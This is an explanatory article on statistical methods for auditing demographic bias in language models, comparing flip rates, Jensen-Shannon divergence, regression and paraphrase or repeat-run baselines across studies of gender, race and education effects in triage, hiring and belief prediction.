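The JSD is 0 if P and Q are identical, and 1 if they have no possible answer in common. It is 0.021 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.0003 for the fall from 0.51 to 0.49. By this measure, the first fall is about 70 times as large as the second, though only the second counts as a flip.

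The JSD can detect an effect with fewer cases than the flip rate because it registers every shift. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with effect sizes they had set. The JSD reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than it would have given false positives. In the MedPerturb analysis, four of the five significant results came from probability-based measures.

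Such measures require access to the model's probabilities, which many closed models don't provide, and they suit short answers rather than long responses. The JSD also ignores direction, so a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 gives the same value as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

### A gender bias that survives the comparison

Regression can show the direction of an effect. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B and 32B short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They scored each biography as the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse", then scored a version with the gender swapped and a matched paraphrase.

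For biography i, let dᵢ be +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. Let Δᵢ be the score of the swapped version minus the score of the paraphrase. The regression finds the β that best fits

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + error.

Since dᵢ is always +1 or −1, the best β is the average of dᵢ × Δᵢ. Suppose one biography scores 0.8 lower after its subject becomes a woman, and another scores 0.2 higher after its subject becomes a man. Then β is (−0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.5. Incidental wording changes that raise some scores and lower others tend to cancel out in the average.

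Across 4,472 biographies, β was about −0.52 for the 8B model and −0.49 for the 32B model, and both figures are very unlikely to be due to chance. Making the person a woman reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40%. However, the scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed the answer. For the 32B model, the gender swap flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

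On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model's excess of flips was not significant (p = 0.093), but the JSD and the regression still detected the bias. The paraphrase baseline therefore doesn't account for every effect, although a study that counted only flips might have missed this one.

This result also raises a doubt about another of the paper's findings. DiscrimEval is a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people. When Yang and colleagues described the person as Black instead of white, the log-odds that Llama 3.1 70B would answer "yes" rose by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. But none of the 14 contrasts involving race, gender or age, including this one, had a significant effect beyond that of a matched paraphrase.

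But none of these tests distinguished increases in the score from decreases. Paraphrases could move the score as far in each scenario as a change of race does, but raise it as often as they lower it, while the change of race nearly always raises it. Only the change of race would then favour one group. The researchers say that their regression applies less directly to these comparisons, but they do not report whether the paraphrases also shifted the scores in a consistent direction. Until someone checks this, the result does not show that the effect of race is merely sensitivity to wording.

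### Running the same text twice

In *EQUITRIAGE*, a study of emergency departments, Young and Matthews (2026) included a control for random variation. They had five models assign patients to one of five levels of urgency, using descriptions based on real hospital records with invented first names. They made a second version of each of 9,346 descriptions, changing the gender and first name. All five models ran at temperature 0, and their answers differed between the two versions in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs.

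For the control, Gemini 3 Flash judged 500 descriptions twice. Its answer changed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%). Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the 11.7% of answers that changed when the researchers swapped name and gender.

The control covered only one model and ran on a different hosting service from the main experiment. Another part of the study suggests that other models are much less stable. There, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each description. Judging by the example they print, this makes the two versions identical, so the remaining flips would be random variation.

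The table compares the two conditions. The direction ratio is the number of flips in which the woman's version was rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the man's version was rated less urgent.

| Model | Flip rate, name and gender swapped | Flip rate, details removed | Direction ratio, swapped | Direction ratio, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
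| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

If the versions are identical, DeepSeek and Mistral change their answers about as often when nothing has changed as they do after a gender swap. Nemotron does so even more often, perhaps because removing the age takes away useful medical information and makes the cases harder to judge. The flip rates alone don't support the conclusion that these three models are sensitive to gender, although Young and Matthews treat any rate above 5% as a sign of such sensitivity.

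Changing only the first name also flipped many answers. When the researchers replaced a name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, the flip rate was 9.9% for DeepSeek and 18.5% for Gemini. Gemini's rate was higher than when they swapped name and gender together. They suggest that a matching name and gender make Gemini's judgement more stable, but they ran its name test on the other hosting service, which may account for some of the extra flips.

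Repeat runs cannot replace a paraphrase baseline. In the MedPerturb study, Yang and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and edit, the answers changed more than random variation would explain. In 12 of those 14, the change did not exceed the effect of a matched paraphrase. Part of the drop from 14 to two may have occurred because the comparison with paraphrases is statistically more demanding.

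### What equal flip rates can hide

DeepSeek's flip rate is almost the same in both columns of the table, but the flips differ in direction. When the name and gender were swapped, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent than the man in 68% of the flips. When the details were removed, the flips were evenly split. In cases of chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 flips and the man as less urgent in 10. Comparing only the flip rates would have missed the model's clear gender effect.

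Similar flip rates can also come from different cases. On the MedQA questions, the 130 answers that changed after a paraphrase could all be among the 137 that changed after a gender swap, or the two groups might not overlap at all. If the gender swap reliably changed some answers that no paraphrase changed, gender would be affecting the answers for those patients. Testing for this would take several paraphrases and repeated runs for each question.

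Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a similar problem with averages. He measured how strongly ten open models preferred stereotyped sentences to alternatives in eight languages, and used reworded English sentences as a baseline. In Hindi, Korean and Swahili, the average preference for stereotypes fell clearly further than rewording could explain. The models' preferences on individual items had changed but were as strong as in English, so the lower average does not show that bias had fallen. An item's score in English correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation.

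Another objection is that paraphrases may not preserve meaning. A slight change in how a patient describes her pain can be a good reason to change the diagnosis. The baseline then includes some justified changes in diagnosis, so a real gender effect has to be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading their null results as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that the edit has no effect.

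*The Audit Decides the Verdict* found no significant difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons between groups of names in hiring, lending and medical triage, after correction for multiple tests. To support a stronger claim, Vohra and Ravikiran then collected more data on hiring and tested whether any penalty in the rankings was smaller than 0.067 positions, the largest that an earlier study had reported for one of the groups. They could rule out any penalty above 0.052 positions. For lending and triage, their data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see what their method could detect. It reliably detected only those of 0.25 positions or more.

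Even when a change in gender, age or education clearly causes a flip, that doesn't prove the model is stereotyping. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether a particular person would believe a news claim. When they changed whether the person had finished high school, Llama 3 8B changed 32% of its predictions. Some of these flips may be justified, since people with different levels of education may believe different things. They therefore also used claims that both groups had believed equally often, and Llama still changed 33% of its predictions.

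They also warn that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model may pick up demographic differences indirectly. On the claims that both groups had believed equally often, Mistral 7B never changed its prediction when the person's education changed. But it wrote that an educated person would be unlikely to believe a sensational claim, and that someone who had not finished school would probably lack the knowledge to judge one.
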